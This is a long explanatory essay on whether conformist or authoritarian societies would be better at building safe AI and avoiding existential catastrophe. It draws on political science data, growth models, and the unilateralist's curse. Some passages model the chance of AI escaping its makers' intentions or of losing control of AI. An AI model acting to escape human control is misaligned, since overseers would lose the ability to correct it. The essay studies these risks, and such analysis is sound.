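# Would a more conformist or more authoritarian society be better or worse at building friendly AI and surviving existential risk?

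## What is being compared, and where does the question come from?

Both AI safety and political science bear on whether a conformist or authoritarian society would handle advanced artificial intelligence better than a free and permissive one. Societies differ in whether citizens can remove their government and in how hard they press people to behave like everyone else. Either difference could plausibly raise or lower the chance that somebody builds a very capable AI safely, and the chance that humanity avoids a catastrophe from which it could not recover. For example, a strict government might halt a reckless project, but it might also punish the engineer who reports that the project is reckless.

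### The outcome

Friendly AI is the older name, from the circle around the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for a very capable AI whose goals are good for humanity. Most researchers now talk about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. An aligned system can still be unfriendly, because its makers may intend something harmful. Suppose a dictator orders a system that finds and discredits his critics, and his engineers build one that does only that. The system is aligned, but few people outside his regime would call it friendly. A hospital system that searched for cures without deceiving the staff or taking over other people's computers would also be aligned, and most people would share its goal.

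An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed everyone would count, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. *Our society lacks good self-preservation mechanisms*, a post on LessWrong, the internet forum where much of this debate took place, lists flawed superintelligence, a repressive totalitarian global regime, and a misguided world government that stops technological progress as separate risks. So a political system can matter both as a protection against catastrophe and as a catastrophe itself.

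### Regimes

An authoritarian regime restricts opposition and does not let citizens remove their rulers in free elections. The political scientist Juan Linz gave the classic account in 1964, using Franco's Spain as his case. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, pick out two of the three elements in his definition: limited pluralism and executive powers without clear bounds. Pluralism under Franco was limited but not absent, since he left the Church, the army and business some independence as long as they did not threaten his rule.

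A totalitarian regime also tries to control private life, belief and association. Stalin's Soviet Union is the usual example. The economist Bryan Caplan opens *The totalitarian threat* by claiming that such governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. The rest, he argues, served to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants of their rulers. The difference matters for technology because a ruler who only wants to stay in power can let scientists disagree about how a machine works as long as they stay out of politics, while one who wants to control belief has more reason to restrict scientific disagreement too.

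Liberal democracy is at the other end. In *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) sort the world's governments into four classes. A closed autocracy, such as China, holds no multiparty elections for the executive. An electoral autocracy, such as Russia, holds them, but its freedom of expression and association or the fairness of its voting falls short of democratic standards. An electoral democracy holds free and fair elections. A liberal democracy, such as Japan, also has a legislature and courts that constrain the executive, protection of civil liberties, and equality before the law. At the end of 2025, they counted 31 liberal democracies, with 7% of the world's people, and 92 closed and electoral autocracies, with 74%. They moved the United States down from liberal to electoral democracy that year, the first time in over half a century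 that it had lost the higher status, though they mark it as a borderline case.

Such classes simplify the governments in them. Sania and colleagues traced the development and use of six AI systems, including a licence-plate reader in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. They found features that make authoritarian practices easier, such as human oversight that users ignore, under both democratic and autocratic governments. They chose the cases partly for the public documentation available, so the findings cannot be used to estimate how common those practices are in each kind of country, but they do show that a democratic constitution does not necessarily prevent them.

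State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is also separate from the type of regime. Nord and colleagues class both China and Somalia as closed autocracies, but the Chinese government can shut down a large city at short notice, while the Somali government has for decades failed to control all the territory it claims. People who admire authoritarian efficiency often have state capacity in mind, and Norway and Japan have plenty of it without being authoritarian.

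### Conformity and tightness

Conformity means adopting a belief or behaviour because others in one's group have adopted it. For example, a junior researcher who thinks a safety test is inadequate might eventually decide it is adequate because none of her colleagues seems worried. This doesn't require state coercion, so it can happen even in the freest country.

Psychologists who compare whole countries mostly measure something close to conformity, which they call tightness. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand 2011) defines a tight culture as one with many strong norms and a low tolerance of deviant behaviour, and a loose culture as one with weak norms and a high tolerance. Michele Gelfand and an international team surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003. Respondents rated six statements about their own country, for example that people there "almost always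 comply with social norms". Tightness scores ran from 1.6 in Ukraine to 12.3 in Pakistan, with a mean of 6.5. Gelfand proposes that a history of threats, such as crowding, famine or hostile neighbours, makes strict coordination worth its drawbacks, and that nations which escaped such threats could allow more latitude.

Tightness might matter for technology because it tends to accompany differences in institutions and innovation. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* links tighter countries to more restrictive institutions and more incremental innovation, and looser countries to openness to new ideas and larger changes.

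Still, a country's tightness score is only a rough stand-in for how conformist its people are. *Conformity to social norm interventions is not amplified in tighter nations* (Acierno, Tedaldi and colleagues, 2026) used data from an experiment with 16,089 people in 42 countries. A control group read a passage of Dickens, while the others saw one of three messages about what people around them thought or did about climate change. One version asked participants to guess how many of their compatriots considered it a global emergency and then gave them the real figure. The experimenters then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a message on social media, and effort at a tedious sorting task that earned money for planting trees. If tightness and conformity were the same thing, the messages should have worked consistently better in tight countries,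 but they did not. This suggests that a society can punish deviant conduct severely without its members taking their opinions from the majority. It does not show that people in tight countries are independent-minded, because the experiment covered a single topic and participants learned about the norm from a researcher's screen rather than from a neighbour's disapproval.

### The two vary separately

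After adjusting for national wealth, Gelfand found a moderate correlation (0.47) between tightness and autocratic rule that suppresses dissent. Gelfand leaves the direction of cause open but thinks it probably runs both ways. Tightness and autocracy each account for only about a fifth of the variation in the other (0.47² ≈ 0.22), so a country can easily be strict in one respect and lenient in the other, as the following selection shows.

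| Country | Tightness, 2000–2003, from Gelfand | Regime at the end of 2025, from Nord and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 10.0 | Liberal democracy |
| Norway | 9.5 | Liberal democracy |
| New Zealand | 3.9 | Liberal democracy |
| Netherlands | 3.3 | Liberal democracy |
| United States | 5.1 | Electoral democracy |
| Singapore | 10.4 | Electoral autocracy |
| China | 7.9 | Closed autocracy |
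| Venezuela | 3.7 | Electoral autocracy |
| Hungary | 2.9 | Electoral autocracy |

Norway is a tight democracy and the Netherlands a loose one. Singapore is a tight autocracy. Venezuela is an autocracy that had weak social norms when it was surveyed, though all 227 respondents lived in Caracas. Norway, which has one of the three highest democracy scores in the world, scored as tighter than China, although the Chinese respondents all lived in Beijing. China and the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based, differ widely in regime but fairly modestly in tightness.

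Single rows are unreliable because the samples were small and unrepresentative, about half of the respondents were students (in Venezuela almost none were), and the two columns are more than twenty years apart. Norms may also have changed in that time, and *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to think they did. But a second comparison gives a similar result. In *Reaction to norm transgressions and Islamization threat*, a study of fewer than 150 people, Germans and Austrians rated their own culture tighter (4.33 on average) than Russians rated theirs (3.50), so living under an autocrat had evidently not led the Russians to think that their neighbours followed the rules. The Russians did express more desire for tightness.

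Hungary would have been the clearest example of a loose autocracy until April 2026, when Viktor Orbán lost an election after 16 years in power and conceded. Turnout was nearly 80%, according to The Indian Express' *What’s next for Péter Magyar*. By September, *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) described a new government working to rebuild the country's democracy. A regime can change course in a weekend, but Hungarians' habits of disapproval probably did not change with it. The case also complicates the definition of an authoritarian regime. If voters could remove Orbán, his government was not authoritarian by the strict test, whatever it had done to the courts and the press. In an electoral autocracy, it is sometimes impossible to know whether voters can remove the ruler until they do.

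### Where the question comes from

One source of the question is a book on global catastrophic risks that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited. They asked Caplan for a chapter, and he wrote on the economics blog Econlib (2005) that most of the other contributors were natural scientists concerned with things like asteroids, nanotechnology and nuclear war. His own subject was the possible emergence of a stable totalitarian world order. His chapter, *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), added a form of government to the risks the book covered.

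In 2012, by contrast, a LessWrong commenter complained that neither candidate in the coming election was promising to get rid of democracy, which he considered a major source of existential risk, especially given its opportunity costs. The thread soon turned to whether a fictional empire in Lois McMaster Bujold's novels was better governed than the modern West. One participant objected that fiction is poor evidence, and that tyrannies are unstable and waste great effort on preventing coups.

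The following year Yudkowsky asked, on the same forum, whether worlds with slower economic growth have a better chance at friendly AI, reasoning that slower growth leaves more time for the research. One reader replied with a joking list of "related questions", such as whether Earths with dumber politicians or an anti-intellectual culture have a better chance, and how much time anyone should spend pondering such things. The joke has a point, because a clever person can invent a story linking almost any feature of a society to the fate of AI. Other readers answered seriously, and the discussion moved from growth rates to regimes and cultures. One expected socialist economic policies to help by weakening the incentive to invent dangerous things and making it easier to fund unprofitable research. Another wanted a society with high trust and little scarcity to be the one that develops AI.

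Bostrom returned to the subject in 2019 with a paper on inventions so dangerous that only far stronger surveillance and global government might contain them. The paper made the case for authoritarianism respectable enough to need an answer.

### Three chances

Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different parts of the question. A good outcome needs humanity to survive until advanced AI exists. It then needs the builders to make a system that does what they intend, and it needs those intentions to be acceptable to the rest of humanity. Call the chance of survival *s*. Call the chance of successful alignment, given survival, *a*, and the chance of acceptable intentions, given both of the others, *g*. The chance of a good outcome is then

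*s* × *a* × *g*.

A regime may improve one of the three while making another worse. Survival depends largely on the world as a whole, since a careful country can be destroyed by a nuclear war between other countries. The other two depend more on whoever builds the system.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an open society has an *s* of 0.9, an *a* of 0.5 and a *g* of 0.8, which gives a product of 0.36. Now suppose that an authoritarian society forces its developers to slow down and test properly, which raises *a* to 0.7 and leaves *s* at 0.9. But its rulers answer to nobody, and the chance that their intentions are acceptable, *g*, is only 0.5. The product is 0.315, so the authoritarian society is worse overall despite being much better at alignment. It would draw level if *g* were about 0.57, and at 0.6 it would come out ahead with 0.378. Raising *g* by 0.1 is therefore enough to reverse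 the result, and nobody can measure *g*.

The product also treats every failure as equally bad, which few people believe. In the invented open society, an AI escapes its makers' intentions 45% of the time, compared with 27% in the authoritarian one. An AI faithfully serves unacceptable intentions 9% of the time in the open society and 31.5% of the time in the authoritarian one. Someone who thinks permanent tyranny is worse than extinction will count this second kind of failure more heavily against the authoritarian society than the product does, while someone who thinks people under a tyranny at least keep some hope of ending it will count it less heavily.

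## Would a society that innovates more slowly have more time to make AI safe?

A conformist or authoritarian society might improve the odds of safe AI by innovating more slowly. If strict norms or a nervous government hold back invention, dangerous AI arrives later, and the people working on safety have more years to prepare. But this helps only if safety work slows down less than everything else, and only if such societies are slow at building AI.

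### The argument from serial work

Labelling a million photographs is parallel work, which ten people can do about ten times as fast as one person. Proving a theorem is serial work, in which each step depends on the one before, so ten mathematicians usually can't do it in a tenth of the time.

*Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (Yudkowsky, 2013) argues that faster growth makes it harder to develop friendly AI (FAI) before unfriendly AI. Yudkowsky thought humanity would most likely fail at the long chain of insights needed for a theory of how an AI can improve itself and keep its goals. He saw this as a mathematical problem, whereas he thought people could cobble together an unfriendly AI from many pieces, using raw computing power to make up for what they didn't understand. A growing economy supplies more researchers and computers, which would speed up this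 cobbling more than the mathematics needed to make AI safe. Yudkowsky wrote that he would prefer a world where unfriendly AI was due in 2055 to one where it was due in 2035. He wanted to know whether a well-meaning person should avoid opportunities to speed up growth. He didn't propose sabotaging the economy, since he expected any such attempt to have a tiny effect.

Some invented numbers illustrate the argument. Let *v* be the speed of research in a society, and suppose that at the starting speed, *v* = 1, a very capable AI is 20 years away and the theory to make it safe is 15 years away. Capability work is parallel, so it takes 20/*v* years. Safety work is mostly serial, so it takes 15/*v*^0.25 years, which falls much more slowly as *v* rises.

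| Society | Years to capable AI | Years to safety theory | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (*v* = 1) | 20 | 15 | Safety, by 5 years |
| Twice as fast (*v* = 2) | 10 | 12.6 | Capable AI, by 2.6 years |
| Half as fast (*v* = 0.5) | 40 | 17.8 | Safety, by 22.2 years |
| Half as fast, with insight work three times slower | 40 | 53.5 | Capable AI, by 13.5 years |

The order changes once research runs about 47% faster than at the start. Slowing everything down by half gives safety a lead of more than two decades, which supports the case for a sluggish society. The last row shows the problem with a conformist one. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a discussion thread on the same problem, cites Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as examples of serial work, which may require a researcher to withdraw for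 years. People who follow their colleagues' opinions closely are unlikely to do that. In the example, conformity only has to make insight work about 2.2 times slower to eliminate safety's lead. Nobody knows the real figure, but the argument clearly works only if a society is slow at building AI and still reasonably quick at thinking about it.

### Would everything slow down together?

If safety work speeds up and slows down exactly as capability work does, capability work takes 20/*v* and safety work takes 15/*v*, so safety finishes first at every speed. If safety had started behind, it would finish second at every speed. A uniform slowdown therefore delays both without changing which finishes first.

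Wei Dai replied to this objection in Yudkowsky's thread. He imagined that unfriendly AI takes 1,000 units of work and friendly AI 2,000, and that the world puts 10 units a year into the unfriendly kind and one into the friendly kind. With no growth, disaster comes in 100 years. With both efforts growing at 5% a year, it comes in about 35. Only a twentieth of the work on friendly AI is done by then in either case, but the stagnant world has 65 more years in which something could change the ratio. Yudkowsky thought the change would probably come from the movement of people worried about AI, which was growing faster than the economy. Another reader pointed out that the movement's growth must depend partly on the economy's. It also depends on politics, because a government that restricts independent associations could suppress the people who might have used the extra decades to improve the ratio.

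Other participants worried about what stagnation does to people. One expected a society with slow enough growth to become bitter and cutthroat. Another thought that voters in a slump would accept more technological risk to restore growth, and would have less patience with cautious dissenters. One answer is that Yudkowsky was comparing 1% growth with 4% growth, and a country growing at 1% need not be in a depression. But Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised an objection that applies even if the slower society is calm and contented. He argued that wars and accidents don't speed up in step with the economy, so a fast-growing world goes through fewer of them before it reaches any given level of technology. He also thought that Yudkowsky's case relied on too many uncertain premises. Yudkowsky replied that reaching that level sooner still leaves less time for thinking that has to be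 done in sequence.

Katja Grace, another researcher who answered Yudkowsky, accepted his other assumptions but drew the opposite conclusion from the argument about parallel work. She argued that if the economy grows and the population doesn't, each person gets more done in a lifetime. One person can then do in sequence what several people would have divided between them, and nobody has to learn the problem from scratch halfway through. On this view, growth effectively gives a thinker more time. Grace's argument implies that the exponent of 0.25 in the example is too low. Once the exponent is above about 0.58, doubling the speed of research no longer reverses the order. How convincing this is depends on what growth supplies. A better search engine or proof checker helps a lone theorist, but a thousand more engineers mostly help people who are assembling things.

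A more basic objection was that research is such a small part of the world economy that almost anything can push it in a different direction from growth. One commenter suggested that a cold war between the United States and China would slow growth but speed up research on technology with military uses. Yudkowsky agreed that research was that small a part of the economy. This matters a good deal for authoritarian societies, because a ruler can keep weapons laboratories well supplied even while consumer goods are scarce.

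### Could slowness itself be dangerous?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster growth usually makes long-run survival more likely. In their simplest model, the yearly chance that humanity destroys itself, called the hazard rate, depends on how advanced technology is. If the hazard rates for all future years sum to *X*, the chance that no such catastrophe ever happens is *e*^(−*X*). If technology stops advancing for good at a level that carries any risk, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is eventually certain. They imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The yearly risk might be lower than today's, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

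Faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer, and so more willing to give up consumption for safety. The hazard rate can therefore rise at first and fall later, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve. In one simulation, the hazard rate today is about 0.1% a year and the chance of long-run survival is 65%. A sudden leap of ten years' worth of technology cuts out ten years of risk and raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This small gain runs against the idea that slower innovation makes a society safer.

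The result is less reassuring if the danger comes from inventing technologies rather than from having them. If every new invention carries a fixed chance of catastrophe, speed doesn't change the total risk unless policy changes, because people eventually run the same experiments. If rushing makes each experiment more dangerous, faster innovation raises the total risk. Training an AI more capable than any before it looks more like running a new experiment than like keeping an old missile in a silo.

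For faster growth to lower the risk, it must also speed up safety measures. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. Technology multiplies the hazard by (1 + *t*)^*k* after *t* years, while safety measures divide it by (1 + *t*)², however fast technology grows. The total risk is finite when *k* = 0.5, but with faster technological growth, at *k* = 1.5, it is infinite and the chance of survival falls to zero. This is very close to Yudkowsky's claim that growth speeds up capability but not safety. So the two sides mostly disagree about whether safety can keep up, which the growth model cannot settle.

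Wealth also reduces risk only if someone uses it to improve safety. *The Economics of p(doom) (2025)* notes that a lack of coordination could stop the hazard from falling, and a critic in the discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that fear of conquest can drive dangerous spending at any level of wealth. The type of regime matters too, because the model has a single planner who weighs consumption against safety for everyone, and a dictator has the planner's power but not necessarily his concern for the population. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may be high. That counts against permanent stagnation, but not necessarily against a moderately slow society.

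A society that innovates slowly also differs from one that pauses only AI. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a developer who can stop capability research while safety research continues. The scenario takes its main figures from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: a 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed, and 40% under stricter regulation, which Gan represents as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to lower the risk that much, each month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard. The 75% and 40% are not estimated from data, but the model helps show how much the extra time matters. If safety research were half as productive, with the risk at full speed still 75%, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57%. If safety research were worthless, the pause would leave a risk of about 76%, slightly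 worse than no pause, because the existing model remains dangerous in the meantime. In a society that is slow because it discourages original thinking, an extra year may leave the risk much closer to 76% than to 40%.

### Is safety still a matter of serial theory?

Yudkowsky's guess about capability has held up well since 2013. Developers reached today's systems largely by training bigger neural networks on more data with more chips, and Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. His guess about safety has held up less well. Many safety researchers now run experiments on trained models to test how they behave or to look for the internal mechanisms behind an answer. A large team can divide up much of this work, and it takes so much computing power that Gan treats safety research, capability research and paying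 customers as competing for the same chips.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the serial argument for this newer field in *A note about differential technological development*. In his toy example, alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If very capable AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year problems, even if that research also completes all 900 parallel years. Soares counts the close study of an AI's thinking as parallel work, since many people could do it at once, and the search for the right concepts as serial.

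Readers questioned whether the four long problems exist. One argued that practical alignment methods might be good enough for systems around the human level, which could then help align their successors. Another pointed out that all of Soares's examples came from mathematics and theory, whereas engineers have often worked much faster in wartime. The reply was that engineers need a well-specified problem, and nobody yet knows how to specify this one. Both sides may be partly right. Engineering methods have given researchers ways to test and adjust current models, but that doesn't show they will work on systems much more capable than the people checking them.

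If important safety problems only show up in advanced models, a society that takes 40 years to build those models may be unable to study those problems for the first 30. Its extra time would then be less useful than it appears in the table.

Capability research has its own serial steps. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory that cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers work on it, because they have to find, install and test each improvement before starting the next. AI training runs also contain computations that depend on earlier ones. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how much of AI research can be done in parallel. If capability has its own bottlenecks and much of safety has become parallel, the gap between the two exponents is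 narrower than Yudkowsky supposed. But AI systems that do research could raise *v* far above anything economic growth could produce. At *v* = 10 in the original example, capable AI takes two years and safety takes 8.4, so even a modest remaining gap could matter a lot.

### Do conformist and authoritarian societies innovate less?

The best-known evidence on regimes is about economic growth. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu, Restrepo and Robinson, 2019) followed 175 countries from 1960 to 2010. Countries often become democratic after an economic slump, which can bias estimates of democracy's effect, so the study compared countries with similar recent growth and adjusted for lasting differences between them. It found that becoming a democracy raised income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years. If research were slower in the same proportion in a world of autocracies,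 *v* in the example would be 0.83, and safety's lead would grow from 5 years to a little over 8. But the gains seemed to come through investment, schooling and health, so the study is only indirect evidence about invention.

In *Culture, Institutions, and the Wealth of Nations* (2017), Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Gérard Roland compared countries' income, productivity and innovation with their scores for individualism, the value people place on personal achievement and standing out from the group. Since wealth might make people individualistic, they tried to isolate the effect of culture by using differences between countries in how common each blood type is. Blood types track ancestry, and so the culture that parents pass on. An increase of one standard deviation in individualism went with 60% to 87% more income, and more individualistic countries also innovated more. Ancestry probably carries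 more than individualism with it, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, and individualism is not simply the opposite of conformity. Still, a difference this large is close to the halving of speed in the table. Gorodnichenko and Roland suggest that individualistic cultures innovate more because they give status to people who do something new. If they are right, a conformist society would lose insight as well as speed, which puts it nearer the table's last row than the row above.

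China's facial-recognition industry shows that repression can also speed up AI. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, matched records of local unrest in China with government purchases between 2013 and 2019. After unrest, the local police bought more facial-recognition technology, and places that had bought more of it saw less unrest later. In the two years after winning a government contract, the companies produced about 49% more software than before, including products for commercial customers. The study compares firms and places inside China, so it doesn't show whether a democratic China would have had a stronger AI industry overall, and facial recognition is a narrow technology. But it does show that we can't infer how fast an autocracy will develop AI from its general rate of growth. The Chinese police paid for better AI because they wanted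 more control, and no comparable customer was paying for a theory of how to make it safe.

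## Does conformity hold people back from reckless steps?

A society that is slow on average can still contain one laboratory that does something disastrous. Conformity might help prevent this, because people who care what their colleagues think are less likely to go ahead alone with something most of those colleagues consider dangerous.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) is the best-known defence of the idea that conformity holds people back from reckless steps. In it, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a step alone, the step is taken too often. They call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their hypothetical cases, scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Publishing the discovery might help others prepare defences, or it might help someone build a weapon. Most of the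 group think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference. In a real case, Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, as many others could have done. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

### The most optimistic person decides

In the model, *N* people consider a step whose true value to everyone is *V*, which is negative if the step is harmful. Nobody knows *V*. Each person's estimate is *V* plus a random error, which is independent of the other people's errors and as likely to be too high as too low. Anyone whose estimate is above zero takes the step. If each person has a chance *p* of wrongly approving a harmful step, the chance that at least one of them approves it is

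1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

Suppose that *p* is 5%, and that each person also wrongly rejects a good step 5% of the time.

| Who decides | Harmful step goes ahead | Good step fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five can act | 23% | Almost never |
| Any one of twenty can act | 64% | Almost never |
| A majority of five must agree | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any one of five can veto | Almost never | 23% |

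Nobody in this example is selfish, and the average estimate is about right. But the person with the highest estimate is the one who acts, and the highest of several estimates is usually too high. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of five estimates exceeds the truth by about 1.2 standard deviations on average, and the highest of twenty by about 1.9. Economists call this effect the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

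A step that one person would wrongly approve 5% of the time is fairly obviously bad. Bostrom and colleagues also consider a less obviously bad step, whose true value is one standard deviation below zero. One person would wrongly approve it 16% of the time, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

Vetoes create the same problem in reverse. When any one of five people can block a step, they block 23% of the good ones. The UN Security Council can fail this way because each of its five permanent members has a veto. Strict societies often guard against recklessness by requiring many signatures, but if a step needs twenty, 64% of good steps fail, including some safety measures. That may be acceptable for a nuclear launch, since wrongly blocking one is unlikely to be a disaster, but not for a vaccine, since wrongly blocking one could lead to many deaths.

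### Three ways of lifting the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which someone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They suggest three ways to do this.

One approach is to share evidence and reasoning before anybody acts. This is often the best option, but people may not know who else is in a position to act, and they may still disagree after a full discussion. In the HIV case, sharing the information widely is itself the dangerous step.

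Each person can also consider what it would mean if her own decision were decisive. If a scientist wants to publish, her choice only matters if everyone else has decided against publishing, and their reluctance is evidence that she has missed something. She should therefore require a higher estimate of the benefit before she acts. Under simple assumptions about the errors in people's estimates, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only if the step looks at least 0.54 standard deviations better than doing nothing. With four people, the threshold rises to 1.

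*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, develops this reasoning with game theory. Its example has 15 people who each judge correctly 75% of the time whether a paper is safe to publish. If they follow their own impressions, at least one will publish a harmful paper about 99% of the time. Rational people would hold back more, but they can't all stay silent whatever they think, because then their silence would carry no information about the paper. In the post's solution, someone with a favourable impression publishes only about 15% of the time. By the same formulas, that reduces the chance of a harmful publication to about 43%, but the group also fails to publish a good paper about 18% of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2% of the time, so asking the others works much better than careful private reasoning.

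The remaining approach lets people believe what they like but has them defer to the group when they act. Bostrom and colleagues' slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". Members of a group could vote, follow existing laws and customs, or, if they cannot communicate, each imagine how a vote would go. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest of five people decide, would cut the chance of a harmful step from 23% to 5%.

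Letting an autocrat decide could prevent as many harmful steps as letting the tallest of five people decide, provided the autocrat judges no worse than the others and can make them obey. This is a real advantage over a society in which anyone may act, but a majority vote among the same five people lets through about one fortieth as many harmful steps as the autocrat would. Without an international agreement, neither arrangement works across borders, because the most permissive country decides for everyone.

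### When everyone makes the same mistake

Voting works this well only because people make different mistakes. If five people take their opinion from the same colleague, they will all be wrong 5% of the time, and a vote will not catch the error. The table shows what happens as copying becomes more common, assuming the person they copy is no wiser than anyone else.

| How often the five copy one person | Harm if any one can act | Harm if a majority must agree |
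|---|---|---|
| Never | 23% | 0.1% |
| One time in ten | 21% | 0.6% |
| Half the time | 14% | 2.6% |
| Always | 5% | 5% |

Conformity of opinion therefore helps if nothing stops people from acting alone, since five people who think alike are no more dangerous than one. But it makes a vote less reliable, because copying opinions even one time in ten makes a majority about five times as likely to approve something harmful. The safest group in this example is one whose members disagree freely and then accept the result of a vote.

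A commenter on another LessWrong post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, made a similar point in advising people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally". If 90% of a population follows one guru, an action he approves of looks like the will of the majority but rests on one person's judgement. The other 10% may follow many different gurus and all agree that he is wrong, and their agreement is arguably better evidence.

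People may find it hard to conform in what they do while still thinking independently, because pressure to conform can easily change what they think as well. The experiment by Acierno and colleagues gives some reason to hope that a society can punish lone action severely without making its members think alike. But a scientist who expects trouble for voicing an unpopular opinion may keep it to herself, and then the vote won't reflect her independent judgement.

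### Has acting alone done more good than harm?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle might have done net harm if everyone had followed it in the past. Mavericks and dissidents often started what people now regard as progress, while existing institutions tried to stop them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most officials who could have leaked them presumably thought it was wrong, so if he had followed an imagined vote among them, he would not have leaked the papers. In *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, the same three writers found it embarrassing that their principle seemed to require Galileo to obey the Church.

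They offer several replies. We may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage. Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the American public. Humanity may also have been lucky, since its many separate gambles on science could amount to one large gamble that happened to succeed.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that two biases may have partly cancelled out. If people in the past deferred too much to authority, the unilateralist's curse would have pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. They suspect that this deference has weakened in science, where researchers now win prizes for originality, and that the curse is more dangerous as a result. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests instead that people's instinct to conform may already offset the curse, in which case a deliberate principle of conformity would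 overcorrect. Either way, the value of extra conformity depends on how much a society already has, so it is more likely to help at a Silicon Valley start-up than in a North Korean ministry.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is more critical of the principle. The post lists things that already discourage people from acting alone, such as loyalty to friends, lost funding, prison, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do something. It argues that adding another general reason for inaction would slow progress almost everywhere. It also argues that people already understand the danger where caution is warranted, as with weapons technology, and that anyone who wants to stop a project should argue about the specific harm. One reader replied that acting alone may suddenly stop being good when technology enters a different phase. This seems right for some technologies, because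 many small successes can outweigh many small failures but not a failure that prevents any further attempts.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, then a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, accepts the mathematics and asks when the curse matters in practice. He gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects. She should almost certainly pass it on to the next stage of development, because later stages exist to find such problems. A market economy also benefits from entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most when there is no such check, which is more likely when there is a small chance of extreme harm, the field is poorly regulated or the technology is new. He puts future AI in all three groups. If he is right, a society with good testing and regulation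 needs less conformity.

All of this assumes that everyone is trying to do what is best for everyone. A company that releases a dangerous product to gain market share may judge the danger correctly but not care enough about it, so asking it to be more modest about its judgement won't help. The principle can also strengthen people who are doing harm. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by withdrawing. If each boss defers to the others, the cartel survives. Deference would also strengthen a repressive government whose officials might otherwise refuse an order.

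### Restraint among scientists

Scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back from risky research. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. Bostrom and colleagues cite this as an example of people creating a joint procedure where none existed. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, where the scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. But the moratorium lasted less than a year, and everyone could expect to resume work afterwards.

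Heritable human genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit, has been a harder test. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to create children until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. Researchers in several countries went on editing embryos in the laboratory, but they did not implant them.

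In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. He had tried to disable a gene called *CCR5* to make the girls resistant to HIV, which their father carried. Doctors already had safer ways to prevent the father from infecting his children. A third edited child was born in 2019.

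He Jiankui's case resembles the unilateralist's curse, since many laboratories had the skills and one went ahead. But he also stood to become famous, so we can't attribute his decision entirely to an honest overestimate of the benefits. The norm did not stop him, and it may have encouraged him to work in secret. Chinese investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval. He had told several American scientists about his plans, and some objected. Their disapproval could have protected the children only if somebody had acted on it, but none of the scientists made the plans public before he did.

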